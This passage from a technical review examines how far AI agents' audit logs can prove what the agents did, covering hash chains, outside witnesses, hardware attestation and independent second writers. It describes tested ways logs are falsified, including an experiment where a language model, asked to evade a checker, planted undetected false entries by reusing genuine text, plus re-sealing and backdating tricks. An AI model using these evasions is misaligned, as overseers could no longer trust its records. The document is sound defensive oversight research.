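| Does the record pass its own format's validator? | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Solozobov's property-by-property scorer | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0 |

Always answering "sufficient" would give an overclaim rate of 0.875, so checking whether a trace exists is only slightly better than not checking. This suggests that the existence of a trace is weak evidence that it can answer a question. The exact rates are less informative, because they depend on which kinds of damage Solozobov chose and how often he applied each. As he points out, they do not estimate how common such gaps are in real systems.

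The last three rows don't support the argument that reviewers should examine each property. Two checks that don't consider what evidence is required to answer the question gave the same verdicts as the scorer that does. The benchmark is probably too easy to show a difference, because all eight complete records were sufficient and all 56 damaged ones were insufficient. A rule that rejects only damaged records would therefore get every verdict right. A harder test would include damaged records that still answer the question, such as a log that lacks the policy version when the question is only who received the email.

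Solozobov also checked his scorer's judgments on the individual properties, and only 56% were correct. The scorer did worst on what the agent had requested and executed, getting 16 of 64 right. It got 48 right on the actor's identity, the same number as a rule that always treated the identity as established. Its overclaim rate of zero is less impressive than it looks, because he set the scorer to answer "insufficient" by default.

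### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Many agents will fall outside both groups because the duty depends on what the system is used for. Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

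Two technical standards on logging may add detail, but neither was final in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, will set requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Zhao reports that it reached its current final-draft stage on 28 August, and ISO's page has listed it as "under publication". The European draft prEN 18229-1 is the logging part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It went to the national standards bodies for comment in May and was "under approval" in late September.

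The draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is more specific about agents. An earlier version (IETF, 2026) already provided for audit trails to record the user's context when an agent acts for a user. The current version is meant to let people reconstruct both the agent's behaviour and its authorization, but its minimum audit fields omit the action's arguments, and each deployment defines its own policy model and compliance criteria. The draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

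Engineers may also use OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software. Its naming conventions for traces of model and tool calls help a reviewer combine logs from different products, but they don't determine which fields a record must contain to support a particular claim.

None of the guidance Zhao could read specifies which records would show whether a particular claim is true, though he could not access the texts of ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1. For now, operators who follow the available guidance have to work out for themselves which records their claims require.

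### How much to keep

The simplest answer is to record everything, because information that was never recorded usually can't be recovered later. Nian and colleagues describe a partial exception, a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the model generates it. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (small units of text) to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, its attribution score was 21–24%, compared with 0–4% for the other methods tested. Even when it works, the method shows which agent wrote a passage but can't restore a missing approval or show whether an action met a policy.

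Keeping detailed records need not slow an agent much. Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers, intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record with the full arguments and output. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. The figure doesn't include the cost of storing the records or having people read them.

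Privacy is a stronger objection. A complete log of the document agent would contain a second copy of every confidential file it opened, and engineers without access to the folder might be able to read it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They suggest redaction, encryption and storing fingerprints in place of content, but have not established which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

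The fingerprint of an attachment lets a reviewer confirm which file the agent sent, provided someone still has the file, but the fingerprint itself can't show whether the file identified a client. A plain fingerprint offers little privacy for short values such as email addresses, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of likely addresses and compare them with the recorded one.

Erman and colleagues propose keeping only the records that a stated assurance need requires. Before deployment, engineers write a profile for each service that lists the records needed for recovery and audit. For an action with outside effects, these include the authorization, the effect, an idempotency key and confirmation of the outcome. The system can discard most of the plans that the agent considered and rejected. It normally keeps a compact record, but records more detail for a limited time when it detects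 warning signs, such as repeated retries or outdated information. It may drop optional detail to save space, but must keep every record that the profile makes mandatory.

The proposal is untested. Erman and colleagues plan to compare their adaptive record with a full trace and a fixed minimal one. Their failure criteria, stated in advance, include achieving savings by losing mandatory evidence and leaving engineers unable to replay an incident from what remains. They also exclude deliberate fabrication of evidence, so the design assumes an honest operator.

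Recording extra detail only after a warning sign will also miss some of the cases that matter. The email to the press address, tx-23, involved one click and one delivery, with no retries or errors, so such a system would probably have kept only the compact record. The mandatory fields therefore have to be sufficient on their own. The engineers must also foresee the questions people will ask, and a client may complain about something no profile covers.

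Selective recording still seems the better default, as long as the operator chooses what to record based on the claims it intends to make. Zhao similarly recommends that an outside log keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For policy P-7, the firm needs to record recipients, fingerprints, grants, times and correlation identifiers, but not the text of any document. If it also promises that its emails identify no clients, it must keep the documents or accept that nobody can check the promise later.

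Retention periods should follow from the claims as well. P-7 allows a person to approve an email in advance, so checking the March claim may require grants from February. The records also have to be kept for the same length of time. If the firm keeps the agent's log for a year but deletes the gateway's log after 30 days, then for most of that year a reviewer can't use the gateway's log to look for emails missing from the agent's log.

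## What tamper-evident logs prove and what they leave open

Retaining a log for long enough doesn't help if someone can rewrite it during that time. Tamper-evident logging lets a reviewer detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them. The main techniques are decades old. Haber and Stornetta published a way to time-stamp digital documents in 1991, and in 1999 Schneier and Kelsey designed logs for machines that an intruder might take over. In 2009 Crosby and Wallach used tree structures to keep proofs short even for very large logs. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on such trees.

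Most 2026 proposals for agents reuse these techniques. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, acknowledges that chaining, signing and offline checking of agent records are not new, and lists several other drafts that do much the same.

### A log of four entries

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the widely used function SHA-256. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Before hashing an entry, the harness has to put it into a fixed format, because software can write the same data in several ways, such as with the fields in a different order, and each version would have its own fingerprint.

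Suppose the document agent's harness keeps the following log as a hash chain. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Action | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the client folder | none | 7f3a |
| 2 | Emails a file to a newspaper | 7f3a | c210 |
| 3 | Emails the summary to the lawyer | c210 | 58be |
| 4 | Reports that it has finished | 58be | e94d |

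A week later, someone changes "a newspaper" to "the lawyer" in entry 2. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes, say, 1b77, but entry 3 still contains c210. A reviewer who recomputes the fingerprints will find that the link between entries 2 and 3 fails, while the other two links hold.

The person who made the change could repair the chain by putting 1b77 into entry 3. That changes the fingerprint of entry 3, so they would have to update entry 4 too. Every link would then match again, and the only sign of the edit would be that the fingerprint of the last entry, called the head, is no longer e94d. A chain therefore protects old entries only if the reviewer has a copy of the head that the editor couldn't change.

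*halo record*, the project page of a small open-source logging package for agents, overstates what a chain proves when the operator holds it. The page claims that such a chain proves nobody edited or reordered anything. It also warns that an operator can delete "the bad day" and re-seal the chain, but an operator can do the same after an edit.

Digital signatures make re-sealing harder for outsiders. The logger signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce valid signatures for altered entries, but the operator usually has the key. Some formats, including *Agent Audit Trail*, another draft submitted to the IETF, make signatures optional. *Agent Audit Trail* links entries with SHA-256, but anyone who can overwrite the file can re-seal an unsigned log.

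### Giving the fingerprint to someone else

An outside party can hold the head without holding the log. To make this practical for busy agents, engineers combine many entries into one fingerprint with a Merkle tree. They join the entries' fingerprints in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one fingerprint, the root, is left. If $h_1$ to $h_4$ are the fingerprints of the four entries, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values, the root is

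$$M = H\big(H(h_1 \| h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \| h_4)\big)$$

To prove that entry 3 belongs to this batch, the operator shows the reviewer entry 3, $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$. The reviewer recomputes the root and compares it with the copy held outside. The proof requires two extra fingerprints for a batch of four entries and about twenty for a batch of a million. The reviewer doesn't need to see the other entries, which helps when they contain confidential material.

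Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a logger of this kind. It closes a batch after a set number of events, 100 in most of their tests, and combines the batch's root $M_t$ with the result for the previous batch:

$$R_t = H(M_t \| R_{t-1})$$

It then publishes $R_t$ on a public blockchain. If the operator later removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer fits.

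The fingerprint can also be recorded without a blockchain. A timestamping authority can sign it together with the time of receipt, or the operator of a transparency log can add it to a public list that accepts no deletions. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (2026), also an internet draft, gives this job to a custodian who is independent of the agent's operator and issues a receipt for each record. The reviewer still has to trust someone, such as the authority or the log's operator. With a blockchain, the reviewer needs the chain to keep running and has to know which account belongs to the agent's logger.

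The witness in halo-record is simpler. It periodically stores the number of entries and the head, which would be "4, e94d" for the example. If the operator then changes or deletes an entry, the fourth entry of the log no longer has that fingerprint. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that the package's author, Brian Kuan, intends to fund his work by hosting witnesses for a fee. This gives him an interest in recommending them, but the argument for an outside witness is sound, because a vendor that runs its own witness can change both copies and its customer then learns nothing from comparing them.

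Outside copies also help against an operator who shows one version of a log to a client and another to a regulator. Each version can be internally consistent, so neither reader would notice the discrepancy from their own version alone. They would notice it if both compared their versions with the same published fingerprint.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections on a synthetic log of 10,000 events by tampering with it at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the end of the log, because no later entry contained the last entry's fingerprint. Adding Merkle trees revealed these too, but only the published roots revealed a second version of the log. The tampering must have left the later fingerprints unchanged, since an attacker who recomputed them would have passed the chain check at every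 position. The perfect detection rates therefore apply only to attackers who don't recompute the fingerprints. If an operator recomputes all of them, only the published roots can reveal the tampering, and only in batches whose roots the operator has already published.

Cost seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to publishing roots more often. If a log records one event per second and the operator publishes a root for every 100 events, the operator has about 100 seconds in which to rewrite recent entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events at this batch size would cost \$6,885 on Ethereum itself but \$2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of ten would shorten the interval to ten seconds and cost about \$23 on the cheaper network. These figures depend on assumed fees.

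Some deployments can't use an outside witness. *PALA-1* (Verteletskyi, 2026) proposes a log format for robots and other devices that are out of contact or forbidden to communicate. While such a device is isolated, nobody outside can receive its log's fingerprints, so a reviewer has to rely on whoever had custody of the device.

### The same log with an entry missing

Now suppose the harness never writes the original entry 2. It logs the opening of the folder, the email to the lawyer and the final report, and numbers them 1 to 3. The email's entry now follows the folder's, so it contains the folder entry's fingerprint, 7f3a. The report's entry contains the new fingerprint of the email's entry. The harness then signs the log and sends its head to a witness.

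| Check | Someone edits entry 2 after sealing | The harness omits entry 2 before sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Links between entries | Fails, unless the editor re-seals the chain | Passes |
| Signatures | Fails, unless the editor has the key | Passes |
| Merkle root with an outside timestamp | Fails | Passes |
| Witness's count and head | Fails | Passes, with a count of three |

The same thing happened with a real harness, the AI coding assistant aider, in the 28 falsified runs by Dai and colleagues. Aider's record left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in the other 14, and its chain verified every time. Because the researchers arranged every falsehood, the result does not show how often harnesses write false records, but it confirms that a working chain does not detect them. Omissions do not require bad intent, since Dai and colleagues also found an unmodified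 harness that dropped some of the model's tool calls from its record.

The failure isn't specific to aider. Let $L$ be the list of entries that the harness submits for sealing. The chain, the signatures, the Merkle root and the witness's copy all depend only on $L$. If the agent takes an action $b$ and the harness leaves it out, $L$ is the same as if $b$ had never happened, so by the two-worlds proof above these checks can't establish that the log is complete. A stronger hash function or ten more witnesses wouldn't help, because they too would work from $L$. The checks can't detect invented entries either, because if the harness submits an entry for $b$, they pass whether or not $b$ happened.

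If action $b$ is missing from the log, timestamps might show a pause where it took place, but the agent could also have been waiting for the model. To tell these apart, the reviewer needs evidence that depends on $b$ itself. A sequence number can provide it if the component that assigns the number also detected the action. For example, if the mail gateway numbers the agent's emails and the log contains only numbers 1 and 3, the reviewer has a gap to investigate. If the harness assigns the numbers itself, it can number only the entries it keeps, which leaves no gap.

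Product descriptions sometimes blur the difference between an entry removed from a log and one never written. The *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), a small open specification for agent records, includes a "sequence completeness check" that requires only the record, the previous fingerprint and the issuer's public key. This check can find a gap in the issued sequence but not an action that never entered it. *halo record* says an operator can leave a log incomplete by deleting entries and re-sealing it or by never writing them, and offers a witness as the remedy for both. A witness can detect the deletion if it stored the count and head beforehand, but it can't detect that an entry was never written.

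### Stating what each mechanism supports

Brömme proposes a format that would make such overstatements easier to spot. It divides an evidence claim into six parts, which he illustrates with an invented approval numbered ae-0042.

| Part | What it specifies | Entry for ae-0042 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What the record is about | A human analyst's approval |
| Property | What the evidence supports | That an approval was on record |
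| Mechanism | How it supports the property | A signed record, a reference in sequence and an anchored fingerprint |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for this to work | The approver's key is valid, logging is active, and the role record and policy version are available |
| Limitation | What the evidence doesn't establish | Actual authority, a wise decision or legal sufficiency |
| Threat scope | What the evidence protects against | Someone later denying or altering the approval |

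"Anchored" means that the operator has placed the fingerprint with an outside service. Brömme applies the same scheme to the mechanisms themselves.

| Mechanism | Property it supports | Assumption it needs | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format and hash | The stored record matches a given fingerprint | The format always gives the same result, and the record still exists | Whether the record is true or complete |
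| Signature | A particular key signed the record | The key is safe and reliably tied to its holder | Honesty, intent or legal responsibility |
| References to earlier entries | The order that the log declares | Someone controls the numbering and can detect gaps | What caused what, or whether other events ran in parallel |
| Outside anchor | The fingerprint existed by a certain time | The anchor is available and others can check it | When the event itself took place |
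| Logger | The event passed through the logging path | The logger works and nothing can silently bypass it | Whether all relevant events passed through |

The first row also requires that the fingerprint come from a source the operator couldn't alter. Otherwise the operator can replace the record and the fingerprint together.

The threat scope matters most when the verdict depends on timing. Approval ae-0042 has a local time of 15:55. Suppose the operator anchors its records every hour, and at 15:57 the agent took the action that needed approval. Someone could write the approval at 15:58, enter 15:55 as its time, sign it and have it anchored at 16:00. Every check would pass, because the anchor shows only that the record existed by 16:00. The evidence protects against later changes to the approval, but this approval was already false when it was written. A firm that requires approval before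 an action needs to either take the approval time from a clock that neither the agent's team nor the approver controls, or anchor the approval before the action proceeds.

Brömme hasn't tested his conceptual model on a system, and it has no rules yet for combining claims or handling conflicting ones. For now, it is useful as a checklist. A vendor that fills in "limitation" and "threat scope" for its log will find it harder to advertise a hash chain as proof of what an agent did.

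### What hardware attestation adds

All of these mechanisms can run in ordinary software, where an administrator could replace the logging program or the policy file and later restore the original. Remote attestation uses hardware to make such a swap detectable. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved software. IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) describes the general architecture, in which signed measurements are evidence for or against a claim that a component is trustworthy.

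TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, applies this to agents. Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that the security company OPAQUE had contributed the specification, which it developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Several of these organisations sell the hardware or services that TRACE relies on. The example record in *TRACE v0.1*, an early draft, is a single signed file whose fields include:

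- the agent's identity and its model;
- the hardware platform and the measurement of the running software;
- the fingerprint of the policy and whether the system enforces it;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- a fingerprint of the tool calls, and their number;
- the verdict of the verifier that examined the measurement.

The project page claims that each field is independently verifiable, but "independently verifiable" can't mean the same thing for every field. Hardware can measure a program that it runs, whereas a label such as "confidential" depends on whoever classified the data.

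AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes the reference implementation, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When cMCP starts in protected hardware, it adds its own code, its configuration and the policy to the measurement. It then checks each tool call against the policy and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain, and at the end of the session it signs a record with a key that never leaves the protected hardware. In ordinary software, anyone with the signing key could rebuild a valid chain afterwards, but the protected hardware is supposed to keep the key from the operator.

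Attestation also improves the evidence for completeness. If the approved code logs every call it handles, an operator can't make it skip one without changing the measurement. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who leave attestation to future work, explain that the reviewer would no longer have to assume the operator kept the logging switched on. The reviewer would instead rely on the measurement matching a published version of the software, which a third party can check. This applies only to calls that reach the program, and an agent with a web browser may be able to bypass it. An operator could also withhold an unfavourable record, since cMCP produces one per session by default and a valid record doesn't show how many other sessions there were.

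A reviewer has to check cMCP's settings as well as the signature. By default, cMCP blocks forbidden calls, but in advisory mode it logs the violation and lets the call proceed, and in silent mode it neither logs nor blocks. It can also run without protected hardware, in which case the record is signed but has no hardware proof.

The hardware can be compromised too. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing less than \$1,000. The attack requires physical access, which an operator that owns the server may well have. A measurement taken at launch also can't show whether someone later exploited a flaw in the program. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* introduces a draft specification for checks during operation, an area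 it calls "largely undefined". Unmitigated Risk, a security blog whose author supports the technology, argues that the existing attestation infrastructure doesn't work at scale.

Even with perfect hardware, the record would show little about an action's effects. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says it currently covers which tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call and which policy was loaded. It doesn't yet cover the server that carries out the call, and it can't establish that the policy was the right one. His narrower account is a better guide to what a buyer gets than chief executive Aaron Fulkerson's claim, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did".

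If the firm had routed tx-23, the email to the press address, through cMCP, the attested record could show that the agent called the email tool and that a particular policy allowed the call. According to AgenTrust, each call's entry in that record contains the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. The entry doesn't include the recipient, and the program that sends the email runs outside the protected hardware. A reviewer would still need the mail gateway's log to find out where the attachment went and whether it arrived.

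## Independent records and how to compare them with the agent's own log

Zhao notes that auditors test whether a company's books are complete by tracing records from independent sources, such as third-party confirmations, into the books. Courts are also cautious about a party's own account. Dai and colleagues named their benchmark after the hearsay rule, which they summarize as meaning that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct. The law is more complicated, but their summary fits an agent's log, which is the harness's record of its own work.

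An action such as editing a local file often leaves no record outside the agent's log. An outside record exists only if the action happens to pass through another system, or if someone installs a second writer, a component that keeps a separate log and that the harness doesn't control.

Without an independent record, a reviewer can't support a claim about all of an agent's actions, because the reviewer can't rule out an unrecorded violation, as the two-worlds proof showed. Zhao calls the need for independent evidence the coverage condition. Either a record of the actions' effects or the log of a gateway that every relevant action must pass through can meet this condition.

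Agent software doesn't come with such a log. Dai and colleagues found that the harness was the only writer in all sixteen frameworks, and they placed each framework on a five-step scale. On the bottom step, the software keeps no lasting record or rewrites the one it has. The second step requires an append-only record by a single writer, and the third requires a second writer whose log someone compares with the first. The fourth adds an outside anchor, and the fifth adds several independent parties. Fourteen frameworks were on the bottom step and two were on the second. Two of the three frameworks with an append-only audit log were still on the bottom step because they rewrite or delete the main record of a session.

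Human annotators checked a sample of 33 of the audit's other findings and agreed with the model on 26. The researchers had set a threshold of 80% in advance, which required 27, so they dropped their claims about those properties. They also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. An operator can still add a second writer to any of these frameworks and choose where to put it.

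### Where a second writer can sit

| Position | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Between harness and model | The harness's requests, including tool results, and the model's replies | Whether a requested action took place; tool results that the harness never sends back |
| In the operating system | Programs started, files changed and other activity on the machine | What happens on other machines |
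| At a gateway | Calls that pass through it, including refused ones | Calls that take another route; what the receiving application did next |
| At the receiving service | The call as it arrived and the service's own response | Everything the agent did elsewhere |

The first position is useful because every harness has to call a model. A proxy there can log the exact tool calls the model requested, even if the harness leaves them out of its own record. But a logged request to send an email doesn't prove that the email was sent, because the harness may refuse the request or carry out a different one.

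Monitoring software in the operating system can detect that a program changed a file, but not which instruction led to the change. *AgentSight* (2025) tries to connect the two using eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs read the agent's encrypted model traffic and monitor the system calls through which software opens files or starts other programs. A reviewer can then link an action to the exchange with the model that preceded it.

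This link can break when the action comes later, for example when an agent saves a script that an unrelated scheduling program runs overnight. According to *AgentLoupe* (2026), AgentSight can't attribute such delayed actions, or actions by processes that the agent didn't start. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and attaches the label to the resulting files and network connections. If an independent process later uses a labelled file, the label carries over. In its developers' own experiments, the tool slowed the system by less than 8% on average, and in case studies it traced attacks of this kind back to the original exchange. It can follow labels only on the machine where it runs.

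Gateways are easier to adopt because many firms already have them. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* describes a commercial version, which the vendor planned to release by the end of September 2026. The gateway records what it allows and refuses in traffic to models, tools and other software. Recording refusals there is useful because a blocked email leaves no trace at its destination. The gateway also covers the tool's call to the system behind it, where the money moves or the data changes. The vendor places fingerprints of the gateway's logs in a transparency log, and a customer can let its auditor run the witness. These are the vendor's descriptions, not test results, and the vendor says a full investigation also requires the application's records to establish the business outcome.

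A firm should therefore choose the observer's position based on the claim it needs to support. The mail gateway is enough for a claim about who received an attachment, if the agent can't send email any other way, but a claim about local files requires an observer in the operating system. Zhao recommends that standards call for a named second writer for every class of consequential action in each deployment, and for routine comparison of the two records.

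It also matters who runs the observer, because an administrator who controls both the observer and the harness can change both records. Brömme suggests that small teams without a separate audit department can approximate independence with separate keys, read-only observers or outside maintainers.

### Comparing the two accounts

A reviewer with two logs has to check each one against the other. In the invented example below, the agent's log covers four emails and the outside log comes from the mail gateway.

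| Email | Agent's log | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to the lawyer | Fingerprint a41c | Fingerprint a41c | Match |
| File to a newspaper | No entry | Fingerprint 0d77 | Omission |
| Invoice to a client | Fingerprint 93e2 | Fingerprint 6b15 | Rewrite |
| Reminder to a supplier | Fingerprint f208 | No entry | Fabrication |

Checking each entry in the gateway's log against the agent's log reveals the omission. Checking each entry in the agent's log against the gateway's reveals the fabricated reminder, which a reviewer looking only for omissions would miss. This second check also reveals the rewrite, because the gateway never handled an attachment with the fingerprint 93e2.

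These findings assume that both logs should contain every email and that the gateway works. If either assumption is wrong, the reminder may have gone out by another route, or a person may have sent the newspaper email from the same account. The comparison shows only that the logs disagree, and the reviewer may need another record to find out why.

Some disagreements between the agent's log and the independent record are harmless. A harness may shorten a long file before saving it, or add an error message that the model never wrote. The reviewer needs exemptions for such cases, but they are difficult to get right, because exemptions that are too narrow constantly flag genuine logs and ones that are too broad can let a false entry pass as harmless.

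### Measuring coverage

Brömme proposes a simple measure of how much of the expected evidence is there. Let $N_{\text{expected}}$ be the number of mandatory events that should have left a record, and let $M$ be the number of those for which there is at least one validated observation. Coverage is

$$C = \frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}}$$

For example, suppose a firm's policy requires the agent's log to contain two records for every external email, the tool call and the approval. The gateway delivered 40 emails from the agent in one week, so $N_{\text{expected}} = 80$. The log contains both records for 39 of the emails and nothing for the fortieth. One tool call appears twice, but repeated observations of an event count once, so $M = 78$ and

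$$C = \frac{78}{80} = 0.975$$

Now suppose the reviewer has no gateway log and takes the number of emails from the agent's log. That log lists 39 emails, so the reviewer expects 78 records, finds 78, and calculates $C = 1$. The missing email is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. Brömme therefore requires an independent source for $N_{\text{expected}}$, such as a workflow specification or a rule at the tool gateway. The action coverage rate of Nian and colleagues needs an outside total for the same reason.

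Even with a good denominator, $C = 1$ doesn't prove that the log is complete. An email sent through a private webmail account may be missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Invented entries don't lower $C$, because it counts only expected events, so a reviewer still needs to check the log's entries against the independent records.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents as they run, applies a similar ratio to a single action. If an action should pass through four stages and three left receipts, its completeness is 0.75. The scheme also produces a separate proof when a control blocks or pauses an action, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake a blocked action for a missing log entry. One rule seems unwise, because it gives a score of 1 to any action that has a receipt but no defined set of expected stages, so actions that engineers failed to anticipate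 can get a perfect score.

### A test on coding agents

Dai and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison so far of agents' own logs with outside logs. They used five harnesses for coding agents: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. Eight of the fourteen programming tasks recreated failures from production systems, and the other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Each run lasted at most seven minutes. Each harness ran every task twice with an Anthropic model and twice with a DeepSeek model, for 140 runs per model. Three of the harnesses were also used for 84 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

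The outside log had two sources. A proxy logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and an observer in the test environment logged the programs the agent started and the files it changed. A program compared this log with the harness's record, one piece of text, tool call or tool output at a time. Each record format needed its own rule, 15 to 26 lines long, for splitting records into these pieces. The exemptions depended only on a record's structure, such as an entry's position, and never on its wording, which a dishonest harness could imitate.

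The comparison found a real fault in SWE-agent's records before anyone planted a false entry. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In the 28 runs of SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records, across 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that contained several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained.

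The harness rejected nearly all of these calls, so the records probably omit few actions that took place, but they do omit these attempts. A record could therefore list an agent's completed actions accurately and still mislead a reviewer about whether the agent had ever attempted a forbidden one. The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

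The experiment measured how many false records the comparison catches, using copies of the records with one change each. Each change removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, by turning a failed test into a passed one) or added an entry for something that never happened.

| Records | Altered records found | Unaltered records flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model; rules written on these records | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
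| DeepSeek model; held-out records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions; 37 with those named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses; rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses; same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the first test, the program could compare each altered copy with its original, which an auditor wouldn't have. In the other tests, it received one record at a time, together with the outside log. On the held-out records, it found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications.

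The false-alarm rate on those 115 honest records is hard to interpret because Dai and colleagues added exemptions after reading them. The program flagged 37 of the records with only the three kinds of exemption they had named beforehand, and one after they added more. Most of the 37 false alarms had the same harmless cause. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the log of model traffic doesn't contain it.

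The test with GPT-5.5 is better evidence because the researchers fixed the rules and all the exemptions before the first run. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no false entries in any of the 84 honest records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had actually dropped those tool calls. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 honest records with the outside log of a different run, and the program flagged all of them.

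One of the two missed alterations changed "failed" to "passed" in the last tool output of a run. This weakness matters in practice because the last output is often the final test result, which a reviewer most wants to trust. The outside log could contain only the exit code of the program that produced the output, a number that shows whether the program succeeded or failed.

The last row of the table is somewhat less certain. The preregistered scoring script couldn't parse opencode's database export properly and found only three of the eight omissions. The researchers later decided to decode the export, and then counted all eight. With the original script, the total would be 47 of 56.

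Running the second writer, a proxy, added only about a millisecond to each model call. The outside log needed to be only 1.08 times as large as the record it checked, but the researchers' version was 2.78 times as large because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

It is unclear how far the results extend beyond short coding tasks. The program looks for identical text in the two accounts, which suits agents that mostly exchange text with a model. For payments or emails, the reviewer would have to match amounts and recipients across different systems, as in the March case. The researchers also used their own script to make the alterations, and a determined opponent might choose ones that are harder to detect.

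### Opponents who know about the outside log

Dai and colleagues tested this by giving a language model the comparison rules, the exemptions and the contents of the outside log, then asking it to add one false entry to each of 100 records, in two rounds of 50, without being detected. The program caught all 65 entries in which the model wrote new text, but missed all 35 in which it reused a genuine sentence from the same run.

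Reuse worked because the program checked only whether the outside log contained a sentence, not how often. For example, if an agent truthfully reported that the tests passed and later broke the code, a dishonest harness could repeat the earlier report at the end. After the first round, the researchers wrote a stricter version in which each entry in the outside log can account for only one entry in the record, except for repeated tool outputs. They told the attacking model about the change, and it failed in all 50 attempts of the second round. The stricter version also flagged two of 21 honest cline records that the original had passed. The results in the table come from the original version.

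A harness can also pass false results to the model. In 14 further runs, the researchers programmed mini-SWE-agent to replace a failing test result with a passing one before either the model or the record received it. The next request to the model contained the false result, so the proxy logged it too, and its log matched the record. But the observer in the environment had logged the test program's exit code, which indicated failure. This revealed the substitution in all 11 runs that had a failing result to replace, and raised no alarm in 14 runs without tampering.

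An exit code is a coarse check, because a program that read a file would still have ended successfully if the harness had misreported the file's contents. The experiment still shows that a log of model traffic isn't enough on its own, because it can establish what the harness reported to the model but not whether the report was true.

All of this assumes that the harness can't avoid the second writer. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by closing every network route except the one through the proxy and denying the harness permission to write entries in the observer's name. They recorded no successful outside connection in the 84 runs. In the earlier runs, the harness had access to database credentials that would have let it forge such entries, though none of the five did.

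It is harder to guard against the operator, because whoever runs the second writer can rewrite its log. For model traffic, the model provider may hold a copy that the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each was byte-for-byte identical to the proxy's copy. When they later added cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. They fetched the first set within 24 hours, but a reviewer who starts months later may find that the provider has deleted its copies. The provider also has no record of what happened on the operator's machines, so a client who distrusts the operator still has no independent evidence of the agent's effects.

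### Receipts from the receiving service

The services an agent calls could provide independent evidence of what the agent did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what it received. The paper compares the service to a notary, who witnesses an act but is independent of the person performing it. The proposed protocol, Sello, is meant to work even if an attacker controls both the agent and the company that operates it. Sello distinguishes that company from the agent's owner, the person or firm the agent acts for.

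Suppose a firm's agent uploads a file to a newspaper's website, and the website takes part in Sello. The protocol works as follows:

1. The agent presents its authorization token, a signed file that shows what it may do. The token also contains the owner's public encryption key and can list the logs that should receive the receipts.
2. The website checks the signature of whoever issued the token. Because the signature covers the owner's key, a compromised agent can't substitute a different key.
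3. The website accepts the upload or refuses it.
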